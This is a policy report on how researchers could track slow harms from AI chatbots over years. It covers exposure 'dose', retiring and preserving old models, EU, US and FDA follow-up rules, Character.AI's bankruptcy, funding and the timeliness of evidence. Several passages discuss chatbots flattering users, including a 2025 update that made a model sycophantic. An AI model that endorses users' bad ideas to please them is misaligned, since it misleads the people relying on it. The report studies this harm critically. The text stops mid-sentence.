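Researchers could calculate each person's dose of a feature that varies by degree, such as flattery. Suppose testers give every version the same set of bad ideas and record how often it endorses them. Version A does so 10 percent of the time, version B 40 percent and version C 5 percent. Researchers would then multiply the hours a person spent with each version by that version's percentage and add the results.

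| | Hours with A | Hours with B | Hours with C | Total hours | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teenager | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 10 + 20 + 2.5 = 32.5 |
| Second teenager | 50 | 0 | 150 | 200 | 5 + 0 + 7.5 = 12.5 |

A study that recorded only hours would treat these two as equally exposed, although the first has had 2.6 times the dose. The calculation works equally well with ninety versions or after a company renames its product.

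The dose estimate is only as accurate as the test used to measure it. A version that doesn't flatter users in a single exchange may do so after a hundred friendly ones, and memory may make it flatter one user more than another. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. Features also tend to occur together. If the warmest versions are also the most flattering, investigators may be unable to tell which feature caused the harm.

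### Keeping old models for retesting

In 2031, researchers may want to score a 2026 version of a model on a feature that nobody thought to measure when it was in use. They would need access to the old version to do this. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies.

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the models' possible welfare. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything seen at other laboratories, but that practical access to old models was still missing.

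The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic does, and a harm that takes fifteen years to appear could emerge after the company is gone. It also doesn't require Anthropic to let outsiders use the stored models. The company made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users and, by request, to developers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says it is not committing to do this for every model, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. That cost is a much stronger reason not to offer fifty old models to the public around the clock than to refuse researchers who need one of them for a week.

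The third limit is that weights are only part of a version. To recreate what a user met on a particular day, researchers would also need the system prompt, the settings and the rules for switching between models, all of which take little storage space. A close reconstruction would also require the user's saved memories, which are private. Even then, retesting can only show how a version behaves, so researchers also have to follow the people who used it to learn how a year of talking to it affected them.

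### How medicine handles products that change

The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices get some updates authorised in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the planned changes, how it will test them, and what risks they could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a polyp detector might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of camera and promise to release the update only if accuracy does not fall.

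Such a plan protects patients from updates that make the detector worse, but it does little to address how a better detector changes doctors' behavior. An update that raised the share of polyps found from 90 to 95 percent would pass easily, yet doctors might rely on it more and search less carefully. For follow-up, the plan would also have to state which updates count as a new exposure. Participants could stay in the same group if an update only made the detector faster, but they would move to a new group if it began suggesting diagnoses.

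The FDA proposed a similar approach for gene therapy itself in its October 2026 draft on individualised genome editing. Patients with the same inherited disease can have different mutations in the same gene, so they may need slightly different products. Under the draft, which is not binding, one licence could cover many variants. MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing* explains how this would work:

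1. The company defines an "Individualized Feature Space", which sets out the parts of the product that may vary and the limits within which they may do so. One such part is the guide RNA, the molecule that directs the editor to the right place in the DNA.
2. A new variant within the limits counts as a manufacturing change. If existing evidence supports it, it needs no new clinical trial.
3. The company still tests each combination of guide RNA and editor for unintended edits.
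4. To widen the limits, the company needs the FDA's prior approval. A change that fundamentally alters the product, or adds significant new risks, may need a new licence.

An AI provider could set similar limits on a chatbot's behaviour, such as a maximum flattery score, and run a full set of safety tests on every version. Investigators could then treat all versions within the limits as one exposure. The limits would have to apply to the finished model, because a company cannot reliably predict how a change in training will affect a chatbot, whereas it can specify a guide RNA exactly. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI suspected that together they had made the model sycophantic, which a limit on flattery would have prevented only if someone had been measuring it.

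Genome editing also differs from AI in that each patient receives one variant, so the draft offers a way to combine evidence from patients who received different ones. It doesn't address a person who has used twenty versions of a model in succession.

Influenza vaccines come closer to that situation. Manufacturers update them regularly as the virus evolves, and someone vaccinated every autumn may receive dozens of versions in a lifetime. Regulators generally accept the new strains without requiring another large trial, and watch for problems each season. This monitoring can detect even rare harms. In 1976, epidemiologists linked an American swine influenza vaccine to about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, per 100,000 people vaccinated, and the government stopped the campaign.

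Epidemiologists could link the illness to the influenza vaccine because each person had received it on a known date and the illness usually followed within weeks. If the illness had taken ten years to appear, many patients would have had several other influenza vaccines by then, and epidemiologists would have struggled to tell which one was responsible. Vaccine monitoring is therefore a good model for tracking AI updates that cause harm within days or weeks. For slow harms, it mainly shows why dates and versions must be recorded.

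### Monitoring systems and following people

Hospitals that use AI already have ways to cope with updates, but most of these methods concern the software. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework Stanford Health Care uses. Staff check whether a system runs without errors, stays accurate as medical practice changes, and still benefits clinicians and patients. For each measurement, the plan names who is responsible and what to do if the results change. Stanford uses the findings to decide whether to update, modify or switch off a system.

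This kind of monitoring can detect a problem within days. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated tools detected a rise in flagged content. Long-term follow-up would have been far too slow to catch this, though it is still needed to find a gradual loss of skill. The two methods handle updates differently, as the polyp detector shows.

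| | Monitoring the system | Following people |
|---|---|---|
| What investigators measure | The detector's errors, accuracy and benefit to patients | The same doctors' unaided detection rates, year after year |
| What they do after an update | Test the new version and set a new baseline | Keep the old baseline and add the update to each doctor's exposure record |
| What they are likely to miss | A gradual loss of skill | A fault that lasts two days |

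Follow-up also depends on system monitoring, because the dates in each doctor's exposure record come from the hospital's log of updates and faults. Keyes and colleagues warn that monitoring is already expensive for hospitals with limited resources, and following the staff would add to that expense.

### Models that nobody can recall

All these remedies assume that a provider controls the model. Some providers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In August 2025, OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for others to run and customise on their own equipment. After the GPT-4o rollback, the commentator Roetzer, quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, pointed out that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model. The provider can publish a corrected version, but people who already have the old one can keep using it, alter it and pass it on.

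Nobody can count the users of an open-weight model. Downloads are a poor guide to exposure, because a single download might serve a million customers of a companion app or sit unused on a laptop. Without a user count, researchers cannot turn reports of harm into a rate. They may not even know which model was involved, because an app company can modify the model and rename it.

A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers has accounts and logs, so it could keep the same version records as OpenAI or Anthropic. People who run a model at home leave no such records, so investigators would have to find them another way. A registry that recruits through schools would include some of them anyway. Investigators could ask them which models they use, but would have to trust their answers.

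Yet open-weight models also come closest to the fixed product that gene therapy follow-up assumes. The weights on a user's own computer do not change until the user replaces them, and researchers can retest them decades later without a company's permission. A research team could give volunteers the same unchanged open-weight model for five years and compare them with people who use a regularly updated chatbot. The main difficulty would be persuading the volunteers to keep using the model as it becomes outdated.

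## Who must watch AI systems after release, and for how long?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York requires a company to follow its users for years. These laws mostly require companies to monitor their systems and report serious incidents. The US FDA can order something closer to long-term follow-up for AI medical devices, but usually for no more than three years. If a harm took five years to appear, researchers would have to find it themselves, and many of the records they needed could already have been lawfully deleted by companies.

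### What the EU requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. "High-risk" covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment, exam marking and decisions about benefits. Providers must collect data on how these systems perform "throughout their lifetime", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*.

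A provider has to monitor a system only during the system's lifetime. If it withdraws the system after two years, it can stop monitoring, even if the harm won't appear for another three years. The monitoring data is meant to show whether the system still complies with the Act. A provider could add tests of users' unaided skills to its monitoring plan, but it doesn't have to.

Suppose a provider releases a polyp detector in January 2029 and a hospital starts using it that month. In January 2034, the hospital discovers that its doctors have become worse at finding polyps without the tool. Three rules determine what investigators could still look up:

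- **Technical documents:** Under Article 18, the provider must keep these for ten years after release, so they would be available until January 2039.
- **Logs:** Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the hospital to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. They could have deleted everything from before July 2033, which is 54 of the 60 months.
- **Names:** The logs need not identify the doctor. The Act requires them to name the people who check the results only for certain biometric identification systems.

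Investigators could therefore learn how the provider built the detector, but perhaps not who had used it or how much. EU data protection law gives companies a further reason to delete records, because they may keep personal data only as long as they need it. The law allows longer storage for scientific research, with safeguards, but a company would need a research plan to justify it.

Article 73 normally requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The Act sets no limit on how many years after release the harm may occur. But the provider has to report an incident only if it sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system was the cause, and a slow harm without a malfunction would probably not count as an incident.

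EU medical device law requires manufacturers to plan "post-market clinical follow-up" or justify not doing so. This follow-up means gathering clinical data on a device throughout its expected lifetime. It could include following patients, but would not normally include testing their doctors.

Many of the AI Act's rules have yet to take effect. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the later deadlines for high-risk systems among the main changes. The rules for these systems now start in December 2027 for the sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

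The start date for monitoring is less certain. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists Articles 72 and 73 as having applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. If that is correct, makers of polyp detectors must already monitor them, two years before most of the other high-risk rules apply.

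A companion chatbot is usually not high-risk under the EU AI Act, so Article 72 does not cover it. The general-purpose model behind it may fall under the EU's code of practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused. For the most capable models, signatories agree to collect feedback after release, give outside evaluators access, and report serious incidents. They must keep records of incidents for at least five years and their main safety documents for ten.

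The code always requires these companies to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, so a company could decide to study dependence, but the code would not require it to contact the same users again five years later.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If a developer redacts parts of a published safety document, it must keep the full version for five years. The law covers only sudden and extreme events, so those documents would contain little about a user's loneliness or loss of skill.

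New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The shorter deadline helps in an emergency but makes no difference when a harm goes unnoticed for years. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, deals more directly with users' well-being. Since January 2026, operators have needed a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

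These reports will be hard to interpret. A rise in referrals could mean that users are more distressed, the company has more users, or its software got better at detecting distress. The reports must not contain personal information, so researchers cannot use them to find out what happened to anyone after a referral. A teenager who becomes isolated over five years but never mentions suicide would not appear in them.

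### What the FDA can order

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to study a medical device after it reaches the market. The FDA can order a study of a moderate- or high-risk device if, for example, a failure would probably have serious health consequences, or if the manufacturer expects many children to use the device.

The FDA can normally order such a study for up to 36 months, and a longer one only if the manufacturer agrees. A three-year study that began at release would miss a harm that took five years to appear. But for devices with significant use among children, the FDA can order a longer study if it needs one to assess effects on growth and development.

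This exception comes closer than any of the AI laws to the follow-up needed for a teenager's companion chatbot, but it probably doesn't apply to one, because a chatbot sold for friendship or entertainment is generally not a medical device. A provider that marketed the same chatbot as a treatment for adolescent depression could come under Section 522.

Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, note that the FDA has acknowledged both the limits of this authority and its lack of resources to expand such studies much. Their paper, published by the Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes a voluntary scheme run mainly by hospitals, manufacturers and technology companies. It would cover only devices that can give different outputs for the same input and could do patients meaningful harm. The scheme has three parts:

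1. **Periodic revalidation.** For devices that adapt to new data, hospitals repeat the manufacturer's original tests to check that the outputs are still acceptable. The intervals between tests grow longer, so that unstable devices show up early and stable ones cost little to check.
2. **Performance monitoring.** For devices whose unpredictability comes from the model itself, hospitals collect errors, safety events and signs of declining performance from their records.
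3. **A shared registry.** Hospitals that use the same device pool their anonymised totals. Unusual results trigger alerts to the manufacturer, the hospitals and, where appropriate, the FDA.

Reusing the original test data keeps the scheme cheap. The scheme would not require hospitals to see the manufacturer's code or the manufacturer to see patient records.

But the schedule would work badly for slow harms. If the first test took place after one month and each interval were twice as long as the last, the tests would fall in months 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, with only five in the first five years. That is reasonable for stable software, but a doctor's loss of skill may become more likely as the years pass. A polyp detector that always gave the same output for the same input might not be covered by the scheme at all.

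The proposed registry also differs from a gene therapy registry because no one can use its anonymised totals to trace the same person from year to year. Hospitals could fix part of this at little cost because they already hold each doctor's results. They could calculate how each doctor's unaided detection rate had changed and share only a summary.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must collect or report | For how long | Does anyone follow users? |
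|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Data on performance; serious incidents | The system's lifetime; documents for 10 years, logs for at least 6 months | No |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Feedback and serious incidents | Incident records for at least 5 years | No |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Full versions of redacted documents for 5 years | No |
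| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | From January 2027, with no end date | No |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals | Yearly from July 2027, with no end date | No |
| Section 522 | Device manufacturers, if the FDA orders it | A study of the device | Usually up to 3 years, longer for some devices used by children | Possibly, if they are patients |

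### When a company fails before the study ends

Even a legal duty to follow users would be of little use if the company closed after three years. To address this problem in gene therapy, the FDA issued two guidance documents in January 2024, on CAR-T products and genome editing. They advised sponsors to plan and fund follow-up that would continue even if the sponsor closed or withdrew its trial application, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene/Cell Therapies*. The guidance is not binding, and specialists at the Boston meeting noted that changes of ownership remain a problem.

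The AI Act has a narrower safeguard. Article 18 requires each EU country to decide how its authorities will keep access to a provider's technical documents if the provider goes bankrupt within the ten years. It does not protect the logs or the contact with users.

Bankruptcy can affect these records. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell substantially all its assets free of other parties' claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If it had promised to pay for a fifteen-year study, the researchers might have had to wait with its other creditors to be paid.

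Character.AI also held unusually detailed exposure records. People talk to its characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, as TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) explains. The archive covers more than 21 million American accounts, and over 2.1 million of them belong to registered minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). With users' consent, researchers could have used it to find out who had used the product, from what age and how heavily.

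State attorneys general saw the same archive as a danger to those users. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer, including effective age checks and a ban on training models on conversations beyond what users had agreed to (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The standard sale contract that the company filed in November contained none of these conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

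The states objected that a buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, quotes Oregon's attorney general warning that a buyer could resell the conversations. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to advise it on privacy, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

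The states also asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, supports a pause because deleting a conversation does not remove what a model may have learned from it. This creates a second difficulty for follow-up, because researchers might later want to retest those models.

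In early December the company chose a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid more than $32 million for the platform. The buyer will receive adult users' information so that those users can keep their accounts and chats, but it will not receive minors' accounts or data, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. The company did not explain in its announcement what will happen to the minors' records.

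Children's conversations with the app may be the most useful records in the archive for studying slow harm. A child who used the app at fourteen in 2024 will turn 25 in 2035. If the company deletes the records, researchers could still interview that person, but would have to rely on memories of using the app eleven years earlier. Keeping the records would leave a child's conversations about sex or suicide on a server for years, although the child never agreed to take part in research.

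An independent custodian could keep only the exposure records a registry needs, without the conversations, and ask families whether they want to take part. It would delete the records of anyone who refused. The EU has a precedent in gene therapy, where the European Medicines Agency can take over a bankrupt company's traceability records.

A provider would have to set this up while it was still solvent. Character.AI's auction took place only 50 days after its bankruptcy filing, which is too soon to design a study, obtain ethical approval and contact two million families. Researchers who recruit participants themselves depend less on the provider. Zhang and colleagues, for example, surveyed Character.AI users through a recruitment website, so the bankruptcy does not prevent them from contacting the same people again.

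### Who could pay?

Contacting the 142,000 people in the registry described earlier every year would cost about $54 million over ten years. That is more than the $32 million bid for Character.AI's whole platform, so it matters who pays and when.

In gene therapy, **the company that makes the product** pays for follow-up. This is fair in principle, because the company profits from the product and knows it best. The company can also afford it, because each treatment sells for a high price. Zolgensma cost about $2.1 million at its US launch, so fifteen yearly phone calls at $50 each would add $750, or less than 0.04 percent. A company that offers a free chatbot may earn less than $50 a year from each user, so the same calls could cost more than it earns.

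Requiring each company to study its own users would also produce poor evidence. Detecting a rise in severe depression from 1 to 1.5 percent a year would require about 12,900 users at the start, and the same number of non-users. An app with 5,000 users could not provide enough people even if everyone took part. If regulators made a hundred such apps run separate studies, each study would be inconclusive. Together, the studies would also count a teenager who used three of the apps as three people.

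**An industry levy** would pay for one shared study. Britain introduced one for gambling in April 2025. Licensed operators pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep from customers' bets, and a fifth of the money goes to research. The levy replaced voluntary donations, which critics said gave the industry too much influence. The registry would cost about five cents per user per year if spread over AI services with 100 million users.

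A levy would still raise money if any one company failed, and a public research council could choose the investigators. But a government would have to decide which companies owe it. Someone running an open-weight model at home would pay nothing, and the developer who gave the model away might pay nothing either.

**A public cohort** would depend least on the industry, though providers would still have to supply the usage logs. Stein and Dunlop want governments to fund research on AI after its release, and governments could begin by adding questions to existing studies. One candidate is the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which recruited almost 11,900 American children aged nine and ten between 2016 and 2018 and has followed them since. If half of them used a given AI system, the study would be large enough to detect a rise in the yearly risk of a harm from 1 to 2 percent, but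 not from 1 to 1.5 percent.

Governments can abandon studies too. The National Children's Study was supposed to follow 100,000 American children from before birth to age 21. The National Institutes of Health closed it in 2014, after spending more than $1 billion, before the main study had begun.

**An escrow account or bond** would secure the money in advance. American law has required this of coal mining companies since 1977. Before digging, a company posts a bond that the government can use to restore the land if the company does not. For the registry, the deposit would have to equal the present value of ten years of contacts:

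Deposit = Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ, for t = 1 to 10

Here Cₜ is the cost in year t and r is the yearly return above inflation. With a return of 3 percent, and if the registry loses participants at the expected rate, the deposit would be about $47 million. If the fund were properly separated from the company's assets, the company's other creditors could not claim it. But few new companies could afford such a deposit, and a regulator would have to set the amount before anyone knew whether the product caused harm.

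Combining these would probably work better than using any one alone. A levy could pay for a shared public cohort, and each provider would only have to supply exposure records for participants who agreed. A much smaller bond could cover the cost of moving those records to a custodian if the provider failed.

### Do developers owe it to users to find out?

So far the case for follow-up has rested on its usefulness. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (August 2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argued that developers also owe it to their users to look for gradual harms. The argument draws on fiduciary duties, the special obligations that people such as trustees have when they hold power over another person's important interests.

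Lange reasons as follows:

1. Developers control features that affect users' mental health, judgement and time, such as a chatbot's personality and memory.
2. Users cannot protect themselves well against the developer's choices, because they can't see how the company trains or monitors the system.
3. Users come to rely on the system as they tell it more about themselves.
4. An assistant for advice or companionship presents itself as acting for the user. By designing it that way, the developer has in effect undertaken to act in the user's interest.
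5. The developer therefore owes the user a duty of care, which includes finding out what it needs to know to exercise good judgement.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Employers also have power over people who depend on them, but that does not make them fiduciaries. Lange thinks developers are different because they make an implied promise, even if their terms of service deny it. A critic could reply that a friendly tone is a product feature and does not amount to a promise. This objection is stronger for a coding assistant than for a companion that tells a lonely user it will always be there.

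If this argument is sound, a developer that could detect a growing harm but doesn't look for it has already breached its duty, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. The developer can detect such harm more easily than a user can because it has data from many people over many months. Lange proposes that developers monitor for gradual drift as well as sudden failures, and decide in advance what to do when they find a problem.

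This is a moral argument, so no regulator can enforce it as it stands. It also doesn't extend to long-term follow-up, because Lange bases the duty on a continuing relationship and on data the developer can already collect. A developer might notice that a teenager was spending more time with an AI companion each month, but its monitoring would show nothing after the teenager deleted the app. To cover a harm that appears five years later, the duty would have to continue after the relationship ends, as a gene therapy sponsor's responsibility continues after the infusion.

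Lange accepts that a duty to investigate must be reasonable, but would not let the developer alone decide what is too expensive. Independent reviewers would examine the company's cost estimates and could publish their findings, which would expose a large company that exaggerated. A small company might be unable to afford a study, and its own study would be too small to detect slow harms anyway. This is another argument for a shared cohort.

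Liability can discourage a company from looking for harm, because it may create evidence against itself. Coleman and Pencina expect the opposite effect in medicine, where manufacturers will want to find faults before they injure patients and lead to lawsuits. Liability can have either effect, depending on whether the fault would come to light anyway. If it would, finding it early saves the company money, but if nobody else would ever connect the harm to the product, investigating only gives people a reason to sue.

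Slow harms are usually of the second kind, because individual users can rarely prove the cause and few would suspect it without a study. The company therefore risks little by not knowing about these harms.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may only partly change this. It covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. Liability normally ends after ten years, but people whose injuries are slow to appear have up to 25. A court can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence it holds, but this rule doesn't cover evidence the company never collected.

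Lawmakers could instead give legal protection to companies that look for harms after release. Gailmard and colleagues propose such protection for prompt incident reports, and since 2005 American law has shielded much of the safety information that hospitals share with patient safety organisations. But injured people may then lose access to evidence they need. As a compromise, lawmakers could protect a company only if independent investigators ran the follow-up study and published the results on a fixed date.

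**Surveillance.** Lange concedes that a duty to know also gives developers more power over users, because developers must observe users more closely to detect what users cannot see themselves. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom. They point to a less intrusive precedent in Britain, where the national statistics office receives anonymised payment data from card companies. Similar anonymised data could show how many teenagers use AI companions late at night, but researchers would need consent to find out how any of them fared later.

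A company could also use the privacy objection to justify designing its system so that nobody can detect harm. Lange would distinguish between a company that limits data collection to protect its users and one that does so to avoid learning of harm. Companies rarely write down the second motive, so Lange wants them to document their decisions for outside reviewers.

Some companies have let in outside assessors. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These assessors examine the models and the companies' safety practices, but they don't track what happens to users later. With similar access, they could check whether a provider's usage logs were complete enough for a registry, but other researchers would still have to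 contact the users every year.

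## Would the results come in time to be useful?

A ten-year study of chatbot users that began today would end in December 2036, when nobody would be using today's chatbots. Work and schooling may also have changed so much that the findings no longer matter. If software finds almost every bowel polyp in 2036, for example, few hospitals will care whether doctors who used a polyp detector in 2027 could still find polyps without it in 2030.

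Social media researchers already face a slower version of this problem. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Science doesn’t yet support broad restrictions on teens’ access to social media* (2023), teenagers in a long study of one app may have moved to another by the time the study ends, and the new app may not have existed when the study began.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what those effects are and be able to change the technology. At first they can change it easily but know too little to justify doing so. By the time they can see the effects, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

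*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time people could measure the damage, so much else depended on the car that changing it had become slow and expensive. A ten-year study seems bound to deliver its results at this later stage.

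Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep monitoring entrenched technologies. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that people who cannot predict any harm cannot tell how much flexibility to pay for. The objection also applies to follow-up. A registry is worth paying for only if investigators have some reason to expect the harm it is meant to detect, so they should screen products first.

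The legal scholar Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compared the dilemma with about forty years of experience and found it less absolute than it sounds. Regulators have controlled many pollutants from new technologies, although late, because scientists already understood how those pollutants did harm. Regulators struggled more when the way a technology did harm was newly discovered, when the harm depended on how people behaved, or when the technology was hard to define. Parson counts the effects of smartphones and social media on adolescents among the harms that depend on behaviour, and AI among the technologies that are hard to define. Slow harms from chatbots also depend heavily on behaviour, so knowledge about them is likely to come late. Late regulation also works only if the damage has not already become irreversible.

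### How late was the evidence on social media?

Facebook opened to everyone aged 13 and over in 2006. By the end of that year, just over half of American teenagers who were online used a social network, according to a Pew survey. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study did not start recruiting until 2016. Its researchers reported in 2021 that more screen time was associated with worse sleep, school performance and behaviour, but such associations do not show which caused which.

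In December 2023 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a review of the evidence. The committee could not conclude that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Most studies had measured people only once, and the links they found were generally small. Studies that tracked sadness over time had mostly found little or no effect. But the committee cautioned that good and bad experiences might cancel out in an average. It took several possible harms seriously, including lost sleep, distraction and unhealthy comparison with others. It also described benefits, such as support for gay and transgender teenagers who lack it offline.

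Seventeen years after Facebook opened, the question was still unsettled. Researchers and campaigners also disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. The committee opposed broad restrictions on young people's access. A few months later, Jonathan Haidt, a professor at New York University, proposed banning under-16s from social media in his best-selling book *The Anxious Generation*.

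The National Academies recommended that public funders support long-term cohort studies and better ways of measuring what people do online. They also asked companies to give researchers access to data, and asked Congress to require it because companies might refuse. Access was already shrinking in 2023, when Twitter and Reddit began charging for data. Reddit's change restricted a source that more than 1,700 scholarly papers had cited.

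Courts and legislatures acted before better studies were available. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s took effect in December 2025. AFP's *Countries move to ban social media for children* (2026) reports that 20 countries had introduced or proposed similar measures by July 2026. Britain was one of them, as ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026) reported in June. But *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) finds that policymakers worldwide tend to prefer safer-design rules over complete bans.

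In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had harmed a child. The verdict came a day after another in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn the $6 million award (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger protections for children to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). The settlement changes the products for all teenagers, although a verdict about one young woman cannot establish how social media affects teenagers in general.

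This history weakens the objection that long studies report too late. Instagram launched in 2010, so a ten-year study that began then would have finished six years before Meta settled, while teenagers were still using the app. The objection applies better to Facebook. Pew found that the share of American teenagers using it fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022, by which time 67 percent used TikTok, a newer app. A study of Facebook alone would have lost most of the teenage use it set out to measure, but one that asked the same teenagers each year which apps they used would have recorded the move to other apps.

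### What a long study can offer before and after it ends

Investigators don't have to wait ten years to publish. In the registry described earlier, about 67,000 of the 71,000 people in each group would remain after a year, enough to detect a rise in severe depression from 1 percent to about 1.16 percent. Testing the accumulated data every year at the usual 5 percent threshold raises the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years from 5 percent to about 19 percent. Investigators can bring it back to 5 percent by using a threshold of about 1 percent for each test. Yearly results are most useful for harms that build up gradually and can't reveal a harm that has not yet begun.

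The strongest reason to start early is that nobody can later measure people as they were before they used a product. Facebook reached American colleges one group at a time from 2004, and economists later compared the mental health of students at colleges that had it with that of students at colleges that didn't have it yet. They published their results in 2022, and the National Academies called the results compelling evidence that the platform could do harm. The comparison was possible because colleges had been surveying students' mental health since 2000, before Facebook existed.

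Measuring the registry's 142,000 members once, at $50 each, would cost about $7 million. The ten years of contacts that follow would cost $54 million. A government could pay for the first round now, while some teenagers have yet to start using chatbots, and decide later whether to continue.

Results can also be useful after a product has gone, because the people who used it are still alive. Researchers in New Zealand measured lead in the blood of children born in 1972 and 1973, when petrol still contained it. In 2017 they reported that the more exposed children had lower IQ scores and lower-status jobs at 38. New Zealand had stopped selling leaded petrol two decades earlier, but children elsewhere were still taking in lead from old paint and water pipes. A late finding about AI would help the original users most if the harm were treatable, as it would be if a hospital could retrain doctors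 who had lost a skill. It would do less for adults who were harmed as teenagers, because they cannot repeat those years.

Findings about a design feature can apply to later products that share it. The National Academies suggest switching off one feature, such as automatic scrolling, for volunteers and comparing them with a control group. But the same feature may have different effects in a different product, and some features are new. Studies of Facebook in 2012 could not have shown what happens when a chatbot remembers years of a user's confidences. Li and colleagues therefore use social media research as a guide to what to measure in AI, without assuming the effects will be the same.

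### Faster sources of evidence

People often complain on social media long before researchers study a problem. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for descriptions of harm from AI. The model selected and summarised 575,000 posts, then grouped them into 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones. It derived the categories from the posts so that they could include harms missing from experts' lists. Complaints that grew over time included AI agents breaching users' privacy, employers adopting AI too early, and grief after a company discontinued an AI companion. Investigators who wrote their questionnaire in 2023 would probably not have asked about that kind of grief.

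To check the selection, researchers read 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. The model was right about 35 of the first group and 49 of the second. Rowe and colleagues report that it found 97 percent of the harm posts in this sample. The share in the full collection is probably lower, because the model rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. If 2 percent of the rejected posts described harm, it missed about a fifth of all such posts:

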